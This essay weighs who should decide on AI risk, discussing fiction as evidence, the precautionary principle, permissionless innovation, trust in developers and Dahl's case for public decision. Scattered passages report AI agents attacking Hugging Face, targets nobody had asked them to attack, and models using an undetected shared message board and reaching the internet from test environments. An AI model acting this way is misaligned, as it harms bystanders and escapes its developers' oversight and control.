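These calculations take the list of scenarios as given. If the list comes from films, screenwriters chose the scenarios to entertain audiences. Yudkowsky made this complaint in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He had found that when advanced AI came up, people mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time.

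Yudkowsky begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and without a successor. That may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off an army of robots, but it would not be much fun to watch. Yudkowsky thinks correcting for our preference for entertaining stories is not enough, because a story has to follow a single course of events. A novelist cannot write that the hero is carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%, whereas a forecaster can and should assign probabilities to different possibilities.

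Starting from a film also skips what he considers the hardest part of the work, finding the possibilities that deserve attention. He measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If it takes 100 bits to pick out one future, the first 98 narrow the field to four candidates, and the last two choose among them. Someone who opens the discussion by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* is acting as if they already had the first 98 bits.

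Yudkowsky thinks people treat films like *Terminator* as historical cases from another planet, where building a clever machine led to nuclear war. He doesn't claim they believe the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date *Terminator* gave for its nuclear war. He admits to having made the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants would not make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

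People who want to dismiss AI risk often find the essay useful, but its author is one of the most pessimistic people in the field. New Humanist quotes his current view of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies". He objects to the films partly because they show a long struggle that humans might win, which makes the danger look manageable. Rejecting *Terminator* as evidence should therefore not automatically lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe, which should depend on the remaining evidence. A preference for drama may have hidden dull failures as well as exaggerated exciting ones.

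Yudkowsky's standard is awkward for him as well. He criticises stories for leaving out probability distributions, but New Humanist remarks that he doesn't use percentages at all. It cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance that superintelligence, once achieved, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century at 5%. Yudkowsky's confidence rests on arguments rather than on a film, and those arguments may be right, but a reader has to examine them step by step like anyone else's.

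A defender of fiction can accept nearly all of this and still use novels to find possible failures, if the evidence for each failure comes from elsewhere. Yudkowsky would reply that remembered fictions stop people from imagining anything for themselves, which he considers the worst damage they do. He gives no experiment to support this, but a researcher could easily test it by showing *The Matrix* to one of two groups and then asking both to list ways an AI system could fail.

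### Precautions that do harm

A precaution can itself cause a disaster or prevent something valuable. Sunstein's best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on the developer, rests on this point. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all", rather than in a bad direction.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to allow an AI system that reads medical scans. The system might miss tumours, and its developer cannot prove that it won't, so the strong principle forbids it. But without the system, tired doctors might miss tumours that it would have caught. Nobody can prove that a ban is harmless either, so the principle also forbids the ban. A partial ban carries some of both risks and fails for the same reason. The regulator can get an answer from the principle only by ignoring either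 the patients the system might harm or those it might help.

Sunstein thinks psychology determines which group people leave out. Because of loss aversion, a loss from the status quo feels much worse than missing a gain of the same size. People therefore see a patient killed by the machine as a loss, but a patient it would have saved as only a missed gain. They also tend to believe that nature is benign, which makes human inventions seem especially suspect. And they tend to overlook the new risks that a rule creates elsewhere.

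Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, thinks that fiction makes these habits worse. In *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022), he worries that relentlessly dark films prepare the public to accept rules that presume an innovation is harmful until it is proven safe. He borrows the term "Black Mirror fallacy" from Louis Anslow, who collects historical examples of technology panics. The fallacy, named after the British television series, is to fear new technologies more than old ones with proven harms, or to fear progress more than stagnation.

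Thierer also feared that talented people would desert AI. He cites the scientist J. Storrs Hall, who argues that careers in nuclear physics collapsed and major discoveries stopped coming after the public turned against nuclear power. Four years later, frontier developers spend so much on computing that dark films have clearly not driven away investment.

His evidence that fiction shapes policy is also weak. He lists films and alarming headlines and infers that they influence the public, which only experiments on viewers could establish. Part of his case relied on experts who said in 2022 or earlier that machines would not match human knowledge any time soon, if ever. That part is much less convincing now, but his argument about missed benefits does not depend on it. He accepts that some precautions will be needed, and wants governments to begin with practical problems such as drone safety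 and the accuracy of medical algorithms, using product recalls and lawsuits when things go wrong.

The obvious reply to Sunstein is that both sides may carry risks without those risks being equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* uses the example of offshore oil. If a country can save enough energy to do without a well, drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible damage, while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. A review of *Laws of Fear* in the magazine *America* similarly argues that scientists agree tobacco and alcohol are major killers, but see no reason to ignore more than 60,000 American deaths a year from industrial toxins.

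Sunstein's charge also has little force against the weak version of the principle, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that, for AI, a weak precautionary principle is compatible with a weak form of its usual rival, the innovation principle, under which regulators should consider how a rule would affect innovation.

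### Sunstein's exception for catastrophes

In an exception that matters a great deal for AI, Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much even a small chance of catastrophic loss should count. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs and distant benefits. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe, so people who fear it can't be accused of neglecting its probability.

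For irreversible harms, Sunstein (2006) suggests something more limited in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He argues that regulators who do not know how large or likely such a harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible, but Sunstein adds that reversibility is worth paying for.

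Sunstein returned to the subject in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could put the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years at 10% rather than 60%. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions as a result.

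That sounds close to Jonas, but Sunstein attaches conditions. Like Gardiner, he wants people to guard against the worst case mainly when they give up little by doing so, and he adds that this worst case should be much worse than the worst case under the alternative. He warns that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also describes a society facing perhaps a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser disasters, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends heavily on even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the disasters that are almost certain to come. He notes that earlier writers used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as model cases for this kind of caution, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

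Often a regulator can avoid the problem because the decision would be the same whatever the probabilities. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and would bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. The exception is therefore a good argument for precautions that cost little compared with what they might save, but a much weaker one for a ban on advanced AI, which would eliminate the gains along with the risks.

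### Rules that outlast the fear

Some critics would accept a temporary precaution if they believed it would be lifted. An article from Santa Clara University's law school argues that decades of films about murderous computers and robots have encouraged audiences to view AI negatively, and that lawmakers should account for this influence before they act. It warns that a pause or moratorium could be hard to lift because of status quo bias, which *Revisiting the status quo bias*, by Xiao, Piara and colleagues, defines as a general preference for sticking with an option one has already chosen. Licensing might last just as long, and could stifle innovation and make the country less competitive.

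*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and concludes that the law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves. It argues that technological forecasts are very unreliable and that early laws bring hidden drawbacks, such as biased enforcement and regulatory capture. But if forecasts are that unreliable, we also can't rely on the forecast that the harm will be small enough for the law to deal with afterwards.

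Legislators can reduce the problem of rules that nobody lifts by including sunset clauses. A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators vote to renew it, so the bias toward inaction favours ending the restriction. New Humanist criticises the European Union's AI Act for requiring periodic reviews but containing no firm sunset clauses. Restrictions sometimes end quickly. OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 language model in 2019 and released it within a year, but a company that wants to sell its products can reverse its own decision far more easily than a parliament can repeal a statute.

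Status quo bias also protects technologies. Once people have grown used to a product, they will resist a law that takes it away, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. If a moratorium is hard to lift and a widely used product is hard to withdraw, the bias favours whichever comes first, and legislators cannot use it to decide which should. Seeing *Terminator* may explain why a legislator supports a moratorium, but the moratorium could still be a good idea.

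### Attention on the wrong danger

A story can be right that a technology is dangerous but wrong about the reason. New America's *Dystopian Sci-Fi and the Fear of Today and Tomorrow's Technology* (2021) gives the example of *Minority Report*, the 2002 film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Critics repeatedly brought up the film when real police forces began using software to predict crime. In the film, the predictions come from three people who can see the future. The real software relied on police records that reflected past bias, so it sent officers back to the neighbourhoods they had always watched most closely. Someone who had learned about the subject from the film might find predictive policing creepy without thinking to ask where the data came from.

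New America also fears that too much dread will leave people unable to act. It cites a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, of whom 75% agreed that the future is frightening and more than 45% said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. The survey is better evidence of distress than of paralysis, since people who feel helpless may still act. New America would keep dystopias but wants more of them to show people a way out.

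The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the idea of a thinking machine is a distraction. He told Gamereactor that the question in older science fiction was whether people should let a machine make their decisions, which he considers an interesting philosophical question. Today the question is whether they should let Amazon make their decisions, and he thinks the answer is plainly no. He sees generative AI as a tool of corporate power rather than a thinking machine, and thinks companies use talk of machines that might think better than people as a smokescreen while they increase their power over people.

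Peter Thiel, a technology investor, worries instead about the state, because he thinks fear of technology invites people to accept an all-powerful government. New Humanist names him among the first to warn that overregulation driven by fear could do more harm than good, and notes that he has invested in AI companies, including Palantir and OpenAI. The magazine's writer explains that fear could lead to tyranny when democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and their citizens find out afterwards what they have lost. The writer's examples from AI are mild so far. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes without legislation, but the institutes can only make recommendations.

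Chiang and Thiel agree that frightening stories about AI can help somebody gain power, but they reach opposite conclusions about whom to fear. Chiang wants people to resist the companies, and one obvious way to do that is through a government strong enough to restrain Amazon. Thiel wants people to beware of that kind of government. Both suspicions may be justified, since a company can use talk of thinking machines to avoid responsibility and a government can use talk of catastrophe to escape limits on its authority.

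Neither suspicion shows that the danger is imaginary. Chiang's account leaves out cases like the one at Hugging Face, where agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The agents' developer is still responsible for what they did, but more public-spirited managers would not by themselves have made the agents follow instructions. Researchers can measure whether stories about extinction draw concern away from present harms, whatever the storytellers' motives.

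## The case for trusting the developers

Two groups would mostly let the people who build a technology handle its dangers, but for different reasons. Supporters of permissionless innovation want many companies to experiment and customers to judge the results, with nobody deciding for everyone. Supporters of the responsible-developer view want a few careful companies to lead, because they think someone will build the technology anyway.

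These views conflict when the leading companies try to agree on a slower pace, though people often merge them because both leave most decisions to companies rather than officials. Amodei wants an agreement to slow down, at least among companies in democracies, and concedes that parts of it would be legally difficult without government support. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, lists cartels and monopolies among his enemies, alongside the precautionary principle.

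### Permissionless innovation

Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that inventors should not, by default, need officials' approval to develop and deploy something new. He thinks people should be free to try an invention unless somebody can make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and should deal with problems later through social norms, voluntary standards and the courts.

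Thierer's main example is the internet, which was closed to commerce until about 1990. In 1982, a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial email over ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, was antisocial and illegal. Thierer thinks the people behind the restriction meant well but could not imagine what they were preventing. Online shops and search engines appeared soon after it ended. The case is valuable because people usually never find out what a ban prevented, though a ban on online commerce is very different from a safety rule.

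Thierer also argues that freedom to experiment makes technology safer. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he writes that early planes, trains and cars were all dangerous, that a strict precautionary principle would have banned them, and that only trial and error made them safer. "Only" is too strong, because rules helped too. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan by OpenAI's chief executive and a colleague, credits seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash testing with making cars broadly beneficial.

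Andreessen makes the economic argument, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem". Information about what people need is scattered among them, so no central planner can collect it. In a market, buyers and sellers act on what they know, and a company that serves its customers badly loses them, so nobody has to trust its motives. Andreessen also cites William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. On that figure, a rule that costs a developer $1 billion in lost profit costs everyone else $49 billion. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths.

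But if developers capture so little of the benefit, they may also bear little of the damage. Customers can punish a company that sells them a bad product, but Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Market discipline protects bystanders only if the law makes companies pay for harming them.

James Czerniawski, who works for a consumer advocacy group, accepts this in The Blaze (2026). He wants companies to answer for concrete failures, and notes that Anthropic traced some of its incidents to badly configured test environments that let models reach the internet. The company can isolate its tests better and improve its monitoring. Czerniawski argues that Amodei can also slow down his own company if he wants to.

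This is sensible advice when people can survive and repair the failures, but trial and error does not work if a single error could be irreversible. Suppose every new model carried a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through 100 models without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Smaller failures might teach developers how to reduce the 1%, but more developers would also mean more models, each with its own risk.

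Developers use a cautious form of trial and error. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says OpenAI's early worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but led the company to "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models and learning from how people use them. Gradual release is a good method if testing stays contained before the release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity test, so a more gradual release to customers would not have prevented it.

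Thierer's exception for a compelling case could cover irreversible disasters. However, he also wants "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm" before regulators impose preventive restrictions, and for an irreversible disaster that evidence would come too late. He is more flexible in a passage from his 2020 book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), where he says innovators should be free to experiment unless people can agree on a compelling reason to stop them. Under that wording, someone could support permissionless innovation for nearly everything and still restrict a few extremely capable AI models. The remaining dispute would be over what counts as compelling, and Technology Liberation Front (2017) admits that neither side has a widely shared definition of technological harm.

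### What developers know and how fast they can act

The responsible-developer view depends much more on the qualities of particular companies. Developers work with their models every day and can run tests that outsiders cannot. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Anthropic had about 60 research teams studying threats, safeguards and economic effects in late 2025. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 even the developers did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law passed then could easily have required pointless paperwork while failing to address the real dangers.

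Developers have the best view of their systems, but they can miss things. thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company detected this only after the attack on Hugging Face. Part of the developers' advantage also comes from controlling access, since outsiders can learn a lot if a company lets them in. When Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

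A stronger argument is that companies can act much faster than legislatures. Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whose kind take a day to say hello, and thinks AI could be transformed in the years Congress takes to pass a law. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own, and in late September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

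A company can also restart as quickly as it stopped. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone will judge when the safety work is good enough. Comparing companies with legislatures also makes governments look slower than they have to be, because an agency with the legal power to block releases does not need a new law for every model. Amodei proposes this kind of agency.

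### Reputation and liability

Developers have selfish reasons to be careful, since accidents can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind the delay. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. Caution can also only improve a developer's reputation if people hear about it.

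Liability works even without oversight beforehand, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying for society but not for the company. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability because he does not think liability is enough on its own.

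### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that a careful company can also improve its rivals. He calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because it helps them succeed commercially. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes his best example, which concerns recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

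This seems plausible, although thezvi worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care. It should work best for practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice. If a practice means giving up a lead, a rival may gain more by ignoring it. The record on embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a company, fits this pattern. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit them, but thezvi finds that the laboratories have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

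He also has a more basic objection, that Anthropic pushes others to build faster when it competes to build the most capable models so that they will pay attention to its example. By thezvi's account, Amodei admits that a company could also set an example from second place. If so, the race to the top gives a careful company a reason to be near the frontier, but not to advance it.

### Someone else will build it anyway

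Amodei's argument for a race to the top has to assume that others will build the dangerous technology anyway, since it would otherwise be a strange reason to build it. If others will, a careful company that stays out removes only its own good influence.

Whether a careful company reduces the risk of disaster by competing depends on how its rivals react. Suppose the risk is 20% if only careless companies compete. A careful company that joins them has an even chance of taking the lead, which would reduce the risk to 10%. If its rivals carry on as before, the overall risk falls to 15%. But suppose the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and the risk becomes 14% with the careful company ahead and 30% otherwise. The overall risk then rises to 22%. Someone will build the technology anyway in both cases, so that fact alone isn't enough to decide whether the careful company should join.

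Every competitor can also use this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI can point to each other, and a Chinese laboratory can point to both. Each may sincerely think it is more careful than the rest, but they cannot all be right. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira complains that Anthropic's decision to build AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so.

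Outsiders also find it hard to tell which company deserves to lead. Amodei led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, but The Decoder reports that he left because he no longer trusted the sincerity of its leaders, who made the key decisions on safety and releases. Anyone who relies on good leaders needs a way to recognise them and to replace them if they change.

If each laboratory continues only because the others do, they all have a reason to stop together. A report summarised by Fudan University concludes that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, and therefore proposes a verified pause across laboratories in several countries. Altman and Pachocki accept that competitive pressures are "hard to escape" and want an international organisation that could slow development when necessary.

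The argument is harder to answer when it concerns China, because no American law binds a Chinese laboratory. Altman argued in 2024 that countries and technologists with a lead had a responsibility to make sure democratic AI prevailed (Fortune, 2024). President Trump, who announced a voluntary safety accord with the companies in September 2026, has said there will be no second place.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. A short delay would therefore preserve most of the lead over China, though the company that delays may lose its lead over its American rivals. A unilateral pause of a year or more could use up the whole lead over China. Stanton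 (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips and better security for model weights. None of this is a reason to leave the decision to companies, since a government that fears China can also choose to move quickly.

### Technical knowledge and political choices

Even an excellent engineer has no special knowledge of what society should want. A dispute in February 2026 illustrates how such questions differ from technical ones. Anthropic was willing to let the US military use its models for nearly everything except domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, which restricted military contractors from doing business with it.

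In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei says current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which he is well qualified to judge. He also worries that the government could legally buy data from private firms and use AI to analyse it on a huge scale. How far a state may watch its citizens is a political question, and knowing how to train a model does not help much in answering it.

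A supporter of Anthropic could reply that a company needs no expertise to refuse a sale, and that Anthropic's refusal was a useful check on the government. That defence of the refusal is fair, but if a few companies settled such questions for everyone, the result would be close to guardianship, the political scientist Robert Dahl's term for rule by people held to know better than the public. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), written after a discussion with Altman, argues that the United States has lasted because of checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses. The author doubts that centralised means will lead to a decentralised future.

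### What the developers say about their own authority

The most prominent developers agree with much of this criticism. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one", as Fortune (2025) reports. In February 2026, he said on a podcast that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who ended up leading these companies, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he lists AI companies as a source of risk just after authoritarian governments, partly because the companies could manipulate their enormous numbers of users.

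Altman wrote in April 2026 that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not just by AI laboratories. In August, he warned again about a handful of companies or people controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). By then, more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). By contrast, AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

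Critics suspect that these statements are self-serving. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) remarks that Amodei favours the kind of regulation his company can afford. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, though he observes that Amodei prepared to take Anthropic public despite his concern, and that his proposals all happen to benefit the company. But some of these proposals would also be expensive for Anthropic. In November, for example, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block the training of frontier models as well as their release.

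The developers have not yet given anyone else much authority through these statements. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself. Altman promises to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles, though the company can still make them when it likes.

Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" weakens the responsible-developer view. If his judgment is good, people should take the warning seriously, and if it is bad, they should not rely on him in the first place. His reason is that a single defecting company is enough to endanger the public. If each of five companies independently had a 95% chance of behaving safely, the chance that at least one would not is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. He can consistently believe that Anthropic should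 build AI and that somebody else should be able to overrule it. The developers' technical knowledge is still a good reason to consult them and to let them respond first in an emergency.

Supporters of permissionless innovation can accept all of this, because they never wanted a few companies to be in charge. The small number of competitors at the frontier is a problem for them. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, points out that a few companies could have controlled the internet too, and argues that it stayed open because particular people chose to keep it that way.

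## The case for public decision

Amodei, Altman and critics such as Karpf all think somebody outside the AI companies should be able to overrule them. Anyone who wants the public to have that power has to answer the old objection that most people do not understand the subject. An essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, describes the current version of this objection, in which many people accept that large technology companies decide alone because only they seem to have the knowledge, money and speed to win an AI arms race against undemocratic rivals.

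Robert Dahl examined the same reasoning about an older technology in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). He thought nuclear weapons were the strongest case for guardianship, because few subjects are as complicated and none could affect as many people.

### Dahl's answer to the guardians

In *On Democracy* (1998), Dahl states the guardians' argument in a persuasive form. The guardians accept that everyone's interests count equally. They claim only that they know better than most people how to serve those interests, and that they are devoted enough to the common good to be trusted with power. People already trust surgeons and pilots with their lives, so it seems inconsistent not to rely on experts when the country's survival is at stake. Most adults can also remember being wrong about what was good for them.

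Dahl replies that a patient who takes a doctor's advice can still refuse the operation. He quotes the adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". Governing also requires moral judgments, in which experts have no special training. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture taken from the book, he asks whether the United States should fire its missiles at Soviet cities after Soviet missiles have struck. An engineer's training helps predict how many people would die, but it doesn't help decide whether killing them would be right once deterrence had failed.

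Many decisions also involve trade-offs between risks. Dahl imagines two strategies for nuclear weapons. The first will probably prevent nuclear war, but a war would kill nearly everyone in the country. The second is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second, so that expected deaths are about 10% of the population under both. People who most want to avoid any war will choose the first strategy, people who most want the country to survive will choose the second, and knowing more about missiles would not settle their disagreement.

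Experts also make mistakes within their own field. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. In 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command still lacked reliable emergency power. These cases do not prove that voters would have done better, though Dahl notes that critics of the warhead decision had used common sense to predict the Soviet response.

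Guardians also have their own interests, and power gives them opportunities to pursue those interests. Dahl distinguishes delegated authority, which people can take back, from alienated authority, which they can recover only by revolution. He adds that nobody has found a satisfactory way to select guardians or remove bad ones.

His last argument is that people develop moral judgment by making decisions and learning from their mistakes, so those who never decide lose the chance to become competent. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it, and it does not apply to mistakes that would leave no one alive to learn from them.

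AI companies are not guardians in Dahl's full sense, because a legislature can still overrule them. But Dahl thought people could lose control without any constitutional change. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes his argument that when people delegate a decision but know too little to set safe terms, they have in practice given it away. In that case, "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship".

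### How citizens could take part

In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), Dahl wants citizens to know enough, without all becoming experts, to judge either an issue itself or whom they can safely trust with it, and on what terms.

He proposed an interactive television service, much like a website today, where citizens could look up political issues at whatever level of difficulty suited them. Commissions of scholars, appointed by professional associations rather than the government, would set out the alternatives and their likely consequences. Citizens could point out what the scholars had missed, and the commissions would have to address any concern that enough people shared.

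He also proposed a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study one issue for a year with help from scholars and then rank the options. It could not make laws, but officials who disagreed with it would have to explain why. A random sample of a thousand usually comes within about three percentage points of the whole population on a yes-or-no question. The minipopulus would be better informed than the population by design, but it might also be unrepresentative in other ways if busy people declined to serve.

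Dahl admitted that his scholars might become guardians themselves. A commission that only offers a choice between releasing an AI model with monitoring and releasing it without has already ruled out withholding the model. Foreign Policy In Focus considers Dahl's remedies mere "tweaking" and would rather eliminate nuclear weapons than teach society to live with them.

### Consent from people who bear the risk

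Physicists have had to consider whether a particle collider could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that the acceptable risk depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the facilities' heads chose to consult. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Physicists are the right people to estimate the chance, but it is hard to see why they alone should decide whether an experiment is worth the risk.

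The principle that people should consent to a risk cannot mean that each person has a veto, because one objector could then stop any technology, and a patient hoping for a cure could stop any ban. Even ordinary driving puts pedestrians at some risk without their consent. The blogger Andy Masley worries that AI could concentrate power, but in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* he calls the complaint that AI isn't being built democratically a fuzzy idea with ominous implications. Democracies do not vote on every new product, and most people would not want them to.

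A more workable version of the consent argument requires consent to the procedure rather than to every decision. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. It also points out that producing better policies does not by itself give anyone the right to govern. On this version, consent is a good reason for public authority over very large risks that people cannot avoid by refusing to buy the product.

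The case for public decision also applies to precautions. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. These conditions sensibly let scientists judge whether a system is safe and the public decide whether it wants one. But the statement makes public support a condition for lifting the ban, not for imposing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how such a ban could work. It says the ban might last for decades, and acknowledges that it would forgo benefits and create some risk of authoritarianism. People who would lose those benefits and face that risk have a claim to be asked before a ban is imposed, too.

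### Conflicts of interest

A developer can misjudge a risk without having bad intentions. Dahl recalls John Stuart Mill's complaint in 1861 that Parliament, in which workers had no representatives, hardly ever looked at a question as a worker would. Mill thought its members saw labour questions as employers did, not that they meant to sacrifice workers' interests.

Profit makes this problem worse when a company receives a larger share of the gains than of the losses. If a company received 2% of the gains, the share Andreessen cites, and bore 2% of the damage from a disaster, it would have no financial reason to take more risk than society would. But if bankruptcy limited its share of the damage to 0.2%, its share of the gains would be ten times its share of the losses, so it could profit from a gamble even if the odds of disaster were ten times higher than society should accept.

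This is a strong reason to take the final decision away from the company, but it does not show who should make it instead. An independent agency or a court might be enough. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) reports that most members of a randomly chosen group of 40 Americans wanted agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who is responsible when AI causes harm.

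Officials and voters have interests too. A government may want tax revenue from AI companies or weapons built with their models, and a minister may want a job at one of the companies later. Voters may own shares or fear for their jobs. But the interests of millions of voters differ and partly offset one another, while a company's managers mostly gain from the same decision.

### Accountability after mistakes

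If a government makes a serious mistake, voters can remove it. A company's managers answer to its board and shareholders, and bystanders can at most sue the company.

Anthropic publishes the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, along with its reasons. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the company has thought hard about the document, but argues that publishing it does not make the company accountable to the people the document affects. People who criticise the text still cannot make Anthropic change it.

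Accountability has limits. Voters choose a government every few years, on every subject at once, so it can survive a bad decision on AI if they like its tax policy. Voters also need to know what happened. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* describes how secrecy around French nuclear tests in Polynesia helped a democratic state expose thousands of civilians to radioactive contamination. And after an irreversible catastrophe, it is too late to punish anyone. So accountability works best when smaller failures come first and the law requires companies and officials to report them.

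### The authority of people who warn

These arguments also apply to the people who tell cautionary tales. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this case in *Democratising Risk*, which first appeared in 2021. In the later book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) examine the small field of researchers who study human extinction and global catastrophe. They argue that its most influential members share an unusual set of values, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines three beliefs:

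- humans should explore becoming something beyond human
- the best future is the one with the greatest total well-being, even if that means creating vastly more people
- effects on the distant future can matter more than effects on anyone alive today.

These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable productivity and control over nature. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would therefore be in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

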